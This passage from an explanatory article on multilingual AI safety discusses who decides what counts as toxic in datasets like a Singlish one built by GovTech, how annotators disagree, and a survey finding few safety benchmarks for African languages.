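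Having local developers does not by itself settle the question. Lim and most of the Singlish team worked for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their examples of toxic comments include a joke that most "sinkies" (a mocking nickname for Singaporeans) prefer cheap things to good ones, and a profane complaint that Singapore has to bow to China and the United States. Some Singaporeans would find these comments offensive, while others would consider them ordinary forum talk. Training a chatbot to refuse the complaint also restricts political conversation, which is a sensitive choice for a government agency to make.

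Speakers of the same language also disagree about what is offensive. The annotators of ToxiChat often differed over English comments, and a word may be an insult from a stranger but a joke between friends. A single label doesn't record these differences, so developers could record how many annotators objected and which groups they belonged to, and give the people a slur targets more say about it. They would also need to update the labels as slang changes.

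Lemofouet and colleagues call for African language communities to take part in defining safety standards. These communities have little published work to build on. In an earlier survey of nearly 300 publications, Yong and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was growing. Lemofouet and colleagues started with roughly 1,500 papers and kept 50 that dealt directly with safety in several languages or in low-resource ones.

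Eight of the regional tests they describe cover Asian languages and three cover African ones. One African test measures refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. UbuntuGuard, from 2026, is the first with questions based on written African safety policies, and Uhura mainly tests whether answers are true. The search covered only English-language studies in large databases, so it could have missed studies written in other languages or published in local journals. But the search terms included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so a failure to look for African tests is unlikely to explain why there are so few.
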